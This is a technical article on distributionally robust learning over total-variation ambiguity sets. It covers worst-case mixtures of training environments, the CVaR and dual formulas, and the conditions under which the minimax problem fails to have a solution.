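# Distributionally Robust Learning over Total-Variation Ambiguity Sets: Worst-Case Mixtures of Training Environments and When the Minimax Problem Has Solutions

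## Environments, worst-case risk and total variation distance

Distributionally robust optimisation is a method for making decisions or training statistical models when the probability distribution of future cases is not known exactly. The modeller specifies a set of candidate distributions and chooses the decision or model that minimises the largest expected loss over that set. Machine learning often needs this method because training data come from several hospitals, regions or subpopulations, and the model is then used on a different mix of them.

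An environment is a source of training data with its own probability distribution. The m environments have distributions P_1, …, P_m. A loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts the true outcome y from the features x. The simplest loss for a classifier is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk R_i(θ) is the model's expected loss in environment i, which under the 0–1 loss is its error rate there.

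A mixture of the environments has weights q = (q_1, …, q_m), which are non-negative and sum to one. Sampling from the mixture means picking environment i with probability q_i and then drawing an example from P_i. Expectations are linear in the distribution, so the model's risk under the mixture is Σ_i q_i R_i(θ). *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) describes pooled training data as a mixture whose weights are the probabilities that a data point comes from each environment. The reference weights, written p, are usually set to these probabilities.

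### Training on the average

The standard training procedure, empirical risk minimisation, picks the θ with the lowest average loss over the pooled training examples. With plenty of data, this approximately minimises Σ_i p_i R_i(θ). An environment that supplies one per cent of the data therefore has a weight of one per cent in the objective, and a model can do very badly there while barely raising its average loss.

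Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured this on bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. A network trained in the standard way classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. Averaging is not the whole explanation, because the network had fitted nearly every training image, including those from rare groups, and the gap appeared only on new images. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, found the same pattern in a simulation. They gave TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, a training set with two majority groups of 45% each and two minority groups of 5% each. On test data split equally among the four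 groups, mean accuracy across groups was about 66% and worst-group accuracy was about 31%.

A small invented example will do for the arithmetic. Three hospitals contribute patients in the proportions p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and a new region has the same kinds of patient in the proportions q = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Two models are on offer, with these error rates:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Risk under p | Risk under q |
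|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.190 | 0.260 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.216 | 0.228 |

Average-risk training on the pooled data selects model A. In the new region model B is better.

The calculation assumes that each hospital's error rates carry over, which is true only if the distribution within each environment stays the same while the proportions change. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) formally states this assumption as subpopulation shift, where the joint distribution of features and outcomes within a group is identical in training and in use, and only the group shares may differ.

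### The robust problem

If the modeller knew q, the remedy would be to reweight the training data. Usually q is unknown, and the robust approach replaces it with an ambiguity set U, the set of all weightings against which the model must do well. The problem is then

inf over θ of [ sup over q ∈ U of Σ_i q_i R_i(θ) ].

This problem can be read as a game between two players. The modeller first chooses θ. An opponent who sees θ then chooses the weighting in U that maximises the risk. The opponent can change only how often each environment occurs, not the patients within each hospital or the model's errors on them. The resulting maximum risk is the robust risk of θ, and the modeller wants the θ that minimises it.

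If U contains only p, the problem is average-risk training again. At the other extreme, U contains every weighting. *Comparing Mixture, Box, and Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets in Distributionally Robust Asset Liability* (2026) uses this set for financial planning and credits it to Zhu and Fukushima (2009), and Sagawa's group uses it for neural networks. Balls, the sets of weightings within some distance of p, lie between these extremes. They suit a modeller who has a rough idea of the future mix and does not want to train against a population made up entirely of hospital 3. *StablePCA* (2025) proposes such a set for cases where domain knowledge, or a little target data, suggests a likely mixture, though it uses Euclidean distance between weightings.

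The general form of the problem has no environments in it. It lets the opponent choose any distribution D from a set 𝒟:

inf over θ of [ sup over D ∈ 𝒟 of E_D ℓ(θ; x, y) ],

where E_D is the expectation under D. Mixtures of environments are the special case in which every D has the form Σ_i q_i P_i.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces this general problem to Herbert Scarf's *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958), which studied how much of an item to buy before demand is known. Scarf assumed that the buyer knew only the mean and variance of demand, and guarded against every distribution with that mean and variance. For decades most research used sets of this kind, which fix a few moments of the distribution, but very different distributions can share the same moments. In Scarf's problem the worst-case distribution puts all its probability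 on two values, and *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that the resulting order does poorly under more likely patterns of demand. In the 2010s researchers turned to sets of distributions close to an estimated one. A few such sets had been used before, including by Calafiore for portfolios in 2007, but *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, 2011) treated a whole family of distances together and showed that for most of them a linear problem stays tractable when made robust. These sets also have a radius, which the modeller can shrink as data accumulate. The method was later extended to continuous distributions, and by the end of the decade it was being applied to deep learning.

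### Infimum and supremum

The formulas above use "inf" and "sup" instead of "min" and "max". The infimum of a set of numbers is its greatest lower bound, and the supremum is its least upper bound. A minimum or maximum must also belong to the set. For example, the function e^(−θ) on θ > 0 has infimum 0 and supremum 1 but attains neither, so it has no minimum or maximum.

An infimum or supremum is attained when some element reaches the bound. In the robust problem, with finitely many environments, finite risks and a closed ball of weightings, the opponent's supremum is always attained, because a linear function on a closed and bounded set of vectors has a maximum. The infimum over θ may not be attained, because the robust risk can approach a value that no parameters achieve. The problem then has an optimal value but no solution. Notation in the literature varies. Kuhn and colleagues write "inf"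 over θ, while Sagawa's group writes "min", which presupposes a solution.

### Total variation distance

A ball needs a distance. The total-variation distance (TV distance) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(p, q) = max over events B of |q(B) − p(B)|.

(For general distributions the maximum becomes a supremum. The total variation of a function, which measures how much the function goes up and down, is a different concept.) For distributions over finitely many outcomes the distance also equals half the sum of the absolute differences, that is, half the L1 distance:

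TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_i |q_i − p_i|.

The two formulas agree because both sets of weights sum to one, so in going from one set to the other, the total weight that some outcomes gain equals the total weight that others lose. The event with the largest difference consists of all the outcomes that gain weight, and the difference is their total gain. The sum of absolute differences counts both the gains and the equal losses, so half of it is also the total gain.

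For the hospitals, with p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the differences q_i − p_i are −0.3, +0.1 and +0.2. Their absolute values sum to 0.6, so the distance is half of that, 0.3. The event "the patient comes from hospital 2 or 3" gives the same distance, because its probability is 0.5 under p and 0.8 under q, and no event has a larger gap. The distance is also the amount of probability that has to move to turn one mixture into the other. In this example, 0.3 leaves hospital 1, with 0.1 going to hospital 2 and 0.2 to hospital 3. The distance is 0 for identical mixtures and 1 for mixtures with no environment in common. In the simulation with TabPFN, moving from shares of 45, 45, 5 and 5 per cent to four equal shares is a distance of 0.4.

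Some papers omit the factor one half. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, a reference work on such distances, defines TV distance with the half and notes that some authors use twice that value. Ben-Tal and colleagues define their "variation distance" as the plain sum Σ_i |p_i − q_i|, which runs from 0 to 2. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) also uses the plain sum, so a radius of ε there allows only ε/2 of the probability to move. Copying a radius of 0.3 from a paper that omits the half into code that includes it would let up to 0.3 of the probability move instead of the intended 0.15. All distances and radii below include the half.

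TV distance has a direct bearing on risk. Kim and colleagues prove that, for a fixed model whose risks in the environments are finite, a change of mixture from p to q satisfies

|Σ_i q_i R_i(θ) − Σ_i p_i R_i(θ)| ≤ TV(p, q) × (largest R_i(θ) − smallest R_i(θ)).

For the proof, let s be the TV distance. The environments whose weights rise gain s in total, and those whose weights fall lose s in total. The change in risk is therefore s times the difference between the average risk of the environments that gained, weighted by their gains, and the average risk of those that lost, weighted by their losses. Both averages lie between the smallest and the largest risk, so the risk changes by at most s times the range.

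For model A, the range is 0.30 and the bound is 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09; the actual rise, from 0.190 to 0.260, is 0.07. For model B, the range is 0.05, the bound is 0.015 and the rise is 0.012. When a model has nearly equal risks in all environments, even a large change of proportions can raise its overall risk only slightly. The bound is also zero for a model that is equally bad in every environment, so the robust problem minimises the risk itself rather than the range.

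### Two kinds of ball

The phrase "total-variation ball" can refer to two ambiguity sets. The environment-level ball contains all weightings q of the given environments with TV(p, q) ≤ r, where r is the radius; the data distribution inside each environment is fixed. The data-level ball, which the survey by Kuhn and colleagues calls the total variation ambiguity set, contains all distributions over individual examples within TV distance r of a reference distribution, such as the pooled training distribution. Data-level balls are relevant to a long-studied problem in robust statistics, because if a fraction r of a dataset comes from an arbitrary contaminating source, the contaminated distribution lies within TV distance r of the clean one. Balls around mixture weights have a shorter history, but the survey mentions one from 2015 that uses the χ²-divergence for the mixture weights of multimodal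 product demand.

Every mixture in the environment-level ball also lies in the data-level ball of the same radius around the pooled distribution. For any event B, we can replace the risks in the bound above with the probabilities P_i(B). These differ by at most 1, so the two mixtures give B probabilities that differ by at most TV(p, q). The data-level ball also contains distributions that no weighting of the environments can produce. For example, in that ball the opponent can make individual patients whom the model misdiagnoses more common, whichever hospital they attend.

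The choice between an environment-level and a data-level ball can decide which model has the lower robust risk. Take r = 0.3 and the two models in the table. In the environment-level ball, the opponent's worst choice is to move 0.3 of the weight from hospital 1 to hospital 3, which raises the risk of model A from 0.190 to 0.280 and that of model B from 0.216 to 0.231. Model B then has the lower robust risk. In the data-level ball, the opponent moves 0.3 of the probability from correctly classified patients to misclassified ones, which raises the risks to 0.490 and 0.516. Model A then has the lower risk, as it does under plain averaging. In general, under the 0–1 loss, a data-level ball adds r to the risk of every model, up to a maximum of 1. If the ball excludes cases that have probability zero under the reference, this holds only for models with nonzero risk under the reference. The ranking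 by average risk does not change, so the robust criterion has no advantage over plain averaging.

The environment-level ball avoids this by assuming that the distribution within each environment does not change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) challenges that assumption. It altered the mix of species within the minority group of the bird photographs, a change that no reweighting of the original groups could represent, and most of the methods it compared lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. It addresses this by allowing some uncertainty within groups as well as between them. When the environments are stable, the smaller environment-level set is the better choice, because the opponent can then vary only the proportions, which are what the modeller expects to change.

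## How a total-variation ball sets the worst-case weights

For a fixed model with risks R_1, …, R_m, the opponent maximises Σ_i q_i R_i over the weightings q with TV(q, p) ≤ r. The loss function and the data affect this problem only through the risks, and the problem has an explicit solution. Below, the risks are finite, r lies between 0 and 1, M is the largest risk, and V(r) is the robust risk at radius r.

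### The greedy rule

The worst-case weights come from moving a total weight of r to the environment with the highest risk. This weight is taken first from the environment with the lowest risk, then from the next lowest once that one has none left, and so on. If the other environments together hold less than r, the highest-risk environment ends up with weight one and part of the radius goes unused.

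To prove that no other weighting does better, let u_i be the weight that environment i gains in going from p to q, and v_i the weight that it loses. Gains and losses have the same total s, with s ≤ r, and no v_i can exceed p_i. The risk under q is

Σ_i p_i R_i + Σ_i u_i R_i − Σ_i v_i R_i.

The second sum is at most sM, and it equals sM when all the gains go to the highest-risk environment. The third sum is smallest when the losses come from the lowest-risk environments, since taking weight from higher-risk ones would subtract more. The greedy rule maximizes the second sum and minimizes the third. Moving more weight never lowers the risk, because each unit goes from an environment with risk at most M to one with risk M. The opponent can therefore use the whole radius, or as much of it as the available weight allows, without lowering the risk.

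As an example, take four environments with reference weights p = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and risks (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9).

| Radius r | Worst-case weights | Robust risk V(r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.29 |
| 0.15 | (0.25, 0.3, 0.2, 0.25) | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | (0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | (0, 0, 0.2, 0.8) | 0.82 |
| 0.9 or more | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.90 |

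At r = 0.15, only environments 1 and 4 change weight. Environment 4's weight rises from 0.1 in the reference mixture to 0.25 in the worst-case mixture. Once r reaches 0.9, the worst-case mixture puts all its weight on environment 4, the case that group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) treats.

### The value as a conditional value-at-risk

After the opponent has taken r from the low-risk end, the worst 1 − r of the reference weight is still in place. The average risk over that part is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the loss over a stated worst fraction of cases. The opponent's r then adds M per unit, so

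V(r) = r M + (1 − r) CVaR_{1−r}.

If an environment straddles the cut-off, only the part of its weight in the worst 1 − r counts. At r = 0.15 the remaining weights are (0.25, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). They contribute 0.275 to the risk, so the CVaR is 0.275 / 0.85, or about 0.324. Adding 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 to the 0.275 gives 0.41, as in the table. The subscript on CVaR is the fraction averaged over, a convention Kuhn and colleagues also use. Other papers, including *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the fraction left out.

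The formula applies to any finite list of outcomes, whether or not they are environments. Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance*, use it to plan robot motion. The outcomes are possible disturbances, and each risk is the cost of a planned path under one disturbance.

A different ambiguity set gives the CVaR without the first term. *Explicit Reformulation of Discrete Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Shida and Ito, 2025) studies a ball that caps every ratio q_i / p_i at 1 + d, and shows that minimising the worst case over it is the same as minimising a CVaR. If the cap is 1 / (1 − r), the opponent removes the same low-risk weight as under total variation, but has to spread it in proportion to the weights that remain. In the example with r = 0.15, the worst-case weights are then about (0.294, 0.353,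 0.235, 0.118) and the risk is 0.324 instead of 0.41. The cap also keeps a tiny reference weight tiny, whereas a TV ball lets the opponent raise it by the full r, even from zero.

### The linear-programming dual

The modeller still has to minimise V(r) over θ, and a maximum inside a minimum is awkward for standard solvers. Duality turns the inner maximum into a minimum. Gains equal losses, so the TV distance is Σ_i max(p_i − q_i, 0), and the opponent's problem is the linear program

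maximise Σ_i q_i R_i subject to Σ_i q_i = 1, v_i ≥ p_i − q_i, Σ_i v_i ≤ r, q_i ≥ 0, v_i ≥ 0.

Attach a multiplier η to the first constraint, a_i ≥ 0 to the second and λ ≥ 0 to the third. The Lagrangian is

η + λr − Σ_i p_i a_i + Σ_i q_i (R_i + a_i − η) + Σ_i v_i (a_i − λ).

Its maximum over non-negative q_i and v_i is finite only if no bracket is positive. The dual problem is therefore

minimise η + λr − Σ_i p_i a_i subject to 0 ≤ a_i ≤ λ and a_i ≤ η − R_i.

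The opponent's program is feasible and has a finite value, so the two optimal values are equal. The best a_i is the largest one allowed, min(λ, η − R_i). Because a_i cannot be negative, η must be at least M. Raising η further adds the increase to the first term, and the a_i can win back at most the same amount, so η = M is optimal. One variable remains:

V(r) = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ M + λr − Σ_i p_i min(λ, M − R_i) ].

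Substituting τ = M − λ turns this into

V(r) = r M + min over τ of [ (1 − r)τ + Σ_i p_i max(R_i − τ, 0) ],

and the minimum over τ is the usual variational formula for (1 − r) CVaR_{1−r}.

In the example with r = 0.15, the optimal λ is 0.8 and the expression equals 0.9 + 0.12 − 0.61 = 0.41. Any other λ gives an upper bound on the robust risk, for instance 0.435 at λ = 0.7. The optimal λ is the rate at which the robust risk rises with the radius r.

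For training, the modeller can now minimise over everything at once:

minimise r M + (1 − r)τ + Σ_i p_i s_i over θ, M, τ and s, subject to M ≥ R_i(θ), s_i ≥ R_i(θ) − τ and s_i ≥ 0.

If every R_i is convex in θ, so is this problem. Farokhi (2023), in *Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance*, derives a similar dual for distributions estimated from noisy samples. Without the noise, his dual reduces to the one above. He used the merged problem to fit a linear regression for loan interest rates, using records with noise added to protect privacy. The risks of a neural network are not convex in its parameters, so solving the merged problem may not find the best θ. The greedy rule still takes little computation at each training step, since it only sorts m numbers.

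### How the value grows with the radius

While environment k is losing weight, V is a straight line with slope M − R_k, because each unit of weight moved raises the risk by that amount. Once k is empty, the opponent takes weight from an environment whose risk is at least as high, so the slope falls or stays the same. V is therefore piecewise linear and concave, with corners only where an environment runs out of weight. In the example, the slopes are 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the corners are at r = 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The dual also proves concavity, because its expression is a straight line in r for each fixed λ, and a minimum of straight lines is concave.

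Concavity means that the first units of radius are the most expensive. If r is no larger than the weight of the lowest-risk environment, then exactly

V(r) = Σ_i p_i R_i + r (largest R_i − smallest R_i).

The bound proved earlier for a change of mixture, TV distance times the range of the risks, is thus the true worst case at small radii. *Robustness Measures* calls the slope at zero the worst-case sensitivity, and treats robust optimisation with a small radius as a trade-off between average cost and this sensitivity. (Because it measures distance without the factor one half, its sensitivity is half the range.)

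This trade-off determines which of the two hospital models in the earlier example is better. The robust risk is 0.190 + 0.30r for model A and 0.216 + 0.05r for model B, and these are equal at r = 0.104. Model A is therefore the better choice for a modeller who expects less than about a tenth of the patient mix to move, and model B is better otherwise.

At small radii, the penalty depends on only two environments, the best and the worst. This is a weakness when the worst environment also has the least data. Suppose the true risk in environment 4 is 0.8 but the estimate is 0.9. The error raises the average risk by 0.01 but raises V(0.15) by 0.025, because environment 4 has a quarter of the worst-case weight.

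### Why the weights jump

The robust risk varies continuously with the risks. If no R_i changes by more than δ, no weighted average of them changes by more than δ, and neither does the largest such average. The worst-case weights, however, can jump. With the same p and r = 0.15, if the risks are (0.1, 0.2, 0.70, 0.69), the opponent gives the 0.15 to environment 3, and the weights are (0.25, 0.3, 0.35, 0.1). If the last two risks are swapped, the 0.15 goes to environment 4 and the weights become (0.25, 0.3, 0.2, 0.25), although the robust risk changes only from 0.399 to 0.398. When the two risks are equal, every split of the 0.15 between them is a worst case.

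Under the greedy rule, a change in rank affects the weights only if it involves the top environment or the partly drained one. In the original example at r = 0.15, environments 2 and 3 could swap ranks without changing the weights, since both keep their reference weight.

These jumps affect training because they can create kinks in the robust risk, even when every R_i is smooth. If the risks are differentiable and the worst-case weighting q* is unique, the gradient of the robust risk is Σ_i q*_i ∇R_i(θ), by Danskin's theorem. As θ passes through a tie, q* jumps and the gradient can jump with it.

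A ball in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_i q_i log(q_i / p_i), reweights smoothly. Its worst-case weights are proportional to p_i exp(R_i / γ), where a smaller γ corresponds to a larger ball, until the ball is large enough to contain the distribution with all its weight on the worst environment. In the four-environment example, γ ≈ 0.66 gives the same robust risk, 0.41, as the TV ball with r = 0.15, but with weights of about (0.276, 0.241, 0.252, 0.231). Every weight has changed, and environment 3 has gained as well as environment 4. An environment with zero reference weight stays at zero, however high its risk. For a small KL radius δ, the robust risk is approximately the average plus √(2δ) times the standard deviation of the risks, so all environments contribute to the penalty, whereas the penalty for a small TV ball depends only on the highest and lowest risks. KL divergence grows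 roughly with the square of a small shift in the weights, so the square root does not make the KL ball harsher. The KL ball takes slightly more computation because finding γ requires a numerical search and, as Farokhi notes, the worst case is a nonlinear convex program, whereas total variation gives a linear one.

### Balls over individual examples

For the data-level ball the formula has the same form, with individual examples in place of environments. Kuhn and colleagues prove it under three assumptions. The set Z of possible examples is compact, which for vectors of numbers means closed and bounded. The loss is upper semicontinuous in the example, so that its value at a limit point is at least the limiting values nearby. Its expectation under the reference distribution is not −∞. Then, for 0 < r < 1, the largest expected loss is

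r × sup over z ∈ Z of ℓ(z) + (1 − r) CVaR_{1−r}[ℓ],

with the CVaR taken under the reference distribution. Their proof also constructs a worst-case distribution. It removes r of the probability from the examples with the lowest losses and places it on examples with the highest possible loss, which exist because of the first two assumptions. (The survey's informal description of this step has high-loss probability moving, but in the proof the low-loss probability moves.)

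The supremum is taken over all possible examples, including ones that never occurred in the data. Suppose that four equally weighted patients have losses 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, for an average of 0.25, and that the largest possible loss is 1. With r = 0.25, the opponent moves the first patient's weight to a new patient with loss 1, which gives a robust risk of 0.5. The restricted ball excludes examples with reference probability zero, so the worst the opponent can do there is move that weight to the patient with loss 0.6, and the robust risk is 0.4. The restricted formula replaces the supremum with the essential supremum, which is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability zero, and a worst-case distribution may not exist.

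Even the restricted ball can put great weight on one data point. With 1,000 training examples and r = 0.1, the example with the highest loss gets weight 0.101, as much as 101 ordinary examples. If that example is mislabeled, about a tenth of the total weight goes to a wrong label.

The environment-level ball is smaller. An argument from events has already shown that its mixtures lie in the data-level ball of the same radius, and an argument from densities shows by how much the distance can shrink. Give each P_i a density g_i with respect to a common measure. For any q in the environment-level ball,

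TV(Σ_i q_i P_i, Σ_i p_i P_i) = ½ ∫ |Σ_i (q_i − p_i) g_i| ≤ ½ Σ_i |q_i − p_i| ∫ g_i = TV(q, p) ≤ r.

The inequality follows from the triangle inequality. It is strict when an environment that gains weight overlaps with one that loses weight, because the changes partly cancel.

The converse fails. Suppose there are three kinds of patient, with P_1 = (0.5, 0.5, 0), P_2 = (0, 0.5, 0.5), and p = (0.5, 0.5). The pooled distribution is then (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). The distribution (0.25, 0.4, 0.35) is at distance 0.1 from it, but no weighting produces it, because every mixture of P_1 and P_2 gives the second kind probability 0.5.

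A mixture can also lie inside the data-level ball of radius 0.1 but outside the environment-level ball of the same radius. For example, the weighting (0.7, 0.3) is at distance 0.2 from p, but it gives the patient distribution (0.35, 0.5, 0.15), which is only 0.1 from the pooled one. The same radius r therefore allows different amounts of change in the two balls, and the difference grows with the overlap between environments.

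At equal radius, the data-level robust risk is at least as high as the environment-level robust risk. If the risks in the four-environment example are error rates, the environment-level value is 0.41 and the data-level value is 0.44 at r = 0.15. At r = 0.5, the values are 0.68 and 0.79, respectively.

### When robustness returns the ordinary classifier

Those data-level values are the plain error rate, 0.29, plus the radius, as in the hospital example. To derive this from the CVaR formula, let a classifier have error rate e under the reference distribution, and use the 0–1 loss. The largest possible loss is 1, provided that Z contains some example which the classifier gets wrong. If e ≤ 1 − r, the worst 1 − r of the probability includes all the errors, so (1 − r) CVaR_{1−r} = e. If e > 1 − r, that worst part consists entirely of errors and contributes 1 − r. Adding r in each case gives

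robust risk = min(1, e + r).

Classifiers therefore rank in the same order as they do by plain error, except that those whose error plus r reaches 1 are tied. Dixit and colleagues similarly bound the probability that a robot violates a constraint by the reference probability plus r. If r exceeds the violation probability that the designer tolerates, no plan can bring this bound down to the tolerated level.

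In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved the general version of this result, which holds for every f-divergence. An f-divergence is a measure of the form E_p[f(q/p)] with f convex and f(1) = 0. Examples include total variation, where f(t) = ½|t − 1|, and KL divergence. The paper uses the restricted ball, but the ranking is the same.

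The first step of the proof is to take any worst-case reweighting of the examples and average the weights separately over the correctly classified and the misclassified examples. The loss is constant within each group, so the expected loss stays the same, and because f is convex, the divergence does not rise. The worst case therefore depends on the classifier only through e. The second step is to show that the worst-case expected loss increases with e until the loss reaches 1.

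In practice, classifiers are trained on a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss, such as the logistic loss, because the 0–1 loss is discontinuous. Hu and colleagues have two further theorems that bear on whether data-level balls behave differently under such a loss. The first assumes an unlimited model class, the true training distribution and a standard family of substitute losses, and shows that robust training has a solution whose predictions match those of the best classifier for the training distribution. It requires f to be differentiable, so it does not cover total variation, whose f has a kink at 1. The second applies to finite data and restricted models with a single real-valued output. It shows that any stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to outliers. This can bring real robustness in regression,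 where the training loss is also the one that matters in use, but in classification the steeper loss is only another substitute for the error rate.

They attribute the problem to the opponent's freedom to weight each example separately. In their remedy, the user sorts the training examples into groups by class, subcategory, or time and place of collection, and the opponent may change only the groups' weights. This is the environment-level problem with an f-divergence in place of the TV distance. The opponent cannot separate a group's errors from its correct answers, so the argument above no longer applies, and two classifiers with equal average error can have different robust risks. For the Pearson divergence and a radius that is not too large, the robust risk is the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the group risks. With total variation, the range replaces the standard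 deviation.

Hu and colleagues compared group-level training with data-level and ordinary training on eight datasets, using linear classifiers and KL balls. They scored each classifier by its error under the worst reweighting of the groups, using classes as groups on all eight datasets and subcategories on four. Group-level training beat ordinary training in 11 of the 12 comparisons, while data-level training beat it in only two and was worse in nine. On the census dataset Adult, the worst-case error was 30.4% for both ordinary and data-level training and 19.1% for group-level training, but group-level training raised the average error from 15.3% to 18.7%. Group-level training minimises the worst-case error used as the score, so its lead is not surprising. The data-level result is more informative, because that method also aims at robustness but was usually less robust to changes in group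 proportions than ordinary training.

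## Ways the minimax problem can fail to have a solution

In 1902 Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a problem to be well-posed: a solution exists, it is unique, and it changes continuously with the problem's inputs. In the robust problem, a solution is a θ that minimizes the robust risk, and the inputs are the reference distribution, the radius and the risks. The opponent's problem of finding a worst-case distribution for a fixed θ can fail the same conditions independently, sometimes without harm to the modeller.

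### Infinite robust risk

Suppose a model predicts a real-valued outcome y by a constant θ, with loss (y − θ)². Under the reference distribution P, let y have mean 0 and variance 1. The ordinary risk is then 1 + θ², and θ = 0 is the only solution. Now put a data-level ball of radius r > 0 around P and let every real number be a possible outcome. The opponent can choose

D_K = (1 − r) P + r δ_K,

where δ_K puts all its probability on the outcome θ + K. This is P with a share r of contamination, so it lies in the ball. The expected loss under D_K is (1 − r)(1 + θ²) + rK², and it grows without limit as K grows. Even with r = 0.001, an outlier at K = 1,000 raises the expected loss of θ = 0 from 1 to about 1,001.

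Every θ therefore has infinite robust risk, so the criterion cannot rank models. Formally, every θ is a minimizer, so solutions exist but are not unique. The optimal value is also discontinuous in r, since it is 1 at r = 0 and infinite at every positive radius.

In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to contamination of this form. If the opponent may only add a share r of contamination, the worst-case risk is 1 − r times the reference risk plus r times the supremum of the loss. A TV ball also lets the opponent delete low-loss probability, which replaces the reference risk with a CVaR. That CVaR is finite here because the reference risk is, so the infinite worst-case risk comes entirely from the added share.

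Restricting the ball to outcomes that are possible under P does not help if P is normal, since the squared loss is still unbounded. If P is the empirical distribution of a finite sample, the restricted ball gives a finite value, but the observation with the highest loss can still dominate it.

### A supremum that no distribution attains

A bounded loss keeps the robust risk finite, but a worst-case distribution may still not exist. Let the loss be z/(1 + z) for z ≥ 0, let the reference distribution put all its probability on z = 0, and let the ball have radius r = 0.1. Moving 0.1 of the probability to z = 9 gives an expected loss of 0.09. Moving it to z = 99 gives 0.099, and the expected loss approaches 0.1 as z grows. The supremum is 0.1, but no distribution in the ball reaches it, because at most 0.1 of the probability can leave zero and the loss is always below 1.

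The environment-level ball has the same defect when there are infinitely many environments. Suppose environment n has risk 1 − 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3, …, and the reference weights put everything on environment 1, whose risk is 0. With r = 0.1, moving 0.1 of the weight to environment 10 gives a mixture risk of 0.09, and moving it to environment 100 gives 0.099. This is the previous example with z restricted to the whole numbers n − 1.

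The modeller's problem can have a solution even when the opponent's does not. If the loss is θ² + z/(1 + z), the robust risk is θ² + 0.1, and θ = 0 is its unique minimiser even though no worst-case distribution exists for any θ. Without a worst-case distribution there can be no saddle point, and training methods that compute a worst case at every step have to use an approximate one.

The supremum can also be unattained on bounded data if the ball is restricted. Let z be uniform on [0, 1] under the reference distribution, let the loss be z, and let r = 0.1. The opponent moves the lowest tenth of the probability and spreads it evenly over the interval from 1 − ε to 1. The unmoved probability contributes 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 to the expected loss, and the moved probability contributes 0.1 × (1 − ε/2), so the total approaches 0.595 as ε shrinks. Reaching 0.595 would require putting probability 0.1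 on the single point z = 1, which the restricted ball doesn't allow because that point has reference probability zero. As Kuhn and colleagues note, the supremum is unattained in this way whenever the loss has a continuous distribution under the reference. The unrestricted ball allows probability to be moved to z = 1, so it attains its supremum of 0.595.

### How probability escapes to infinity

The example with loss z/(1 + z) fails because the opponent can move a fixed share of the probability arbitrarily far away. In standard terms, the family of distributions available to the opponent is not tight. A family is tight if, for every ε > 0, a single compact set holds at least 1 − ε of the probability under every member.

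A data-level TV ball on an unbounded set of examples is not tight. Kuhn and colleagues prove this for a wider class of divergences, and the argument for total variation is short. Let the ball have radius r, with 0 < r < 1, and let C be any compact set. Let z₀ be a point outside C that has probability zero under the reference distribution P. Such a point always exists if, for example, the set of examples is unbounded and convex. The mixture (1 − r)P + r δ, where δ is the point mass at z₀, is at TV distance exactly r from P and puts at least r of its probability outside C. So no compact set holds at least 1 − r/2 of the probability under every distribution in the ball.

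Tightness matters because, by Prokhorov's theorem, a family of distributions is weakly compact exactly when it is tight and weakly closed. Weak convergence means that the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges. In a weakly compact family, every sequence has a subsequence that converges weakly to a member of the family. If the opponent's sequence approaches the supremum of the expected loss, that member attains it, provided the expected loss does not drop in the limit. In the example, the opponent's sequence keeps probability 0.9 at zero and moves the other 0.1 to ever larger z. No subsequence converges weakly, because the 0.1 eventually leaves every compact set. The restricted ball around the uniform distribution is tight, since all its distributions lie on [0, 1], but it is not weakly closed, because the opponent's sequence there converges weakly to a distribution outside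 the ball.

Some divergences avoid this weakness. A TV ball can raise the probability of a possible event from t to min(t + r, 1), however small t is. For divergences that penalise large probability ratios more than linearly, such as KL and χ², Kuhn and colleagues show that the highest probability an event can reach falls to zero with t, and that the balls are always weakly compact. For a χ² ball of radius ρ, the highest probability is t + √(ρt(1 − t)), as long as this is at most 1. With ρ = 0.04, the opponent can raise an event's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the same as in a TV ball with r = 0.1. But the opponent can raise a probability of 0.0001 only to about 0.0021 in the χ² ball, compared with 0.1001 in the TV ball. Optimal-transport balls limit the opponent differently, by making longer moves of probability use up more of the radius. In *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization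 under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026) guarantee that a worst-case distribution exists in these balls by assuming that the transport cost outgrows the loss.

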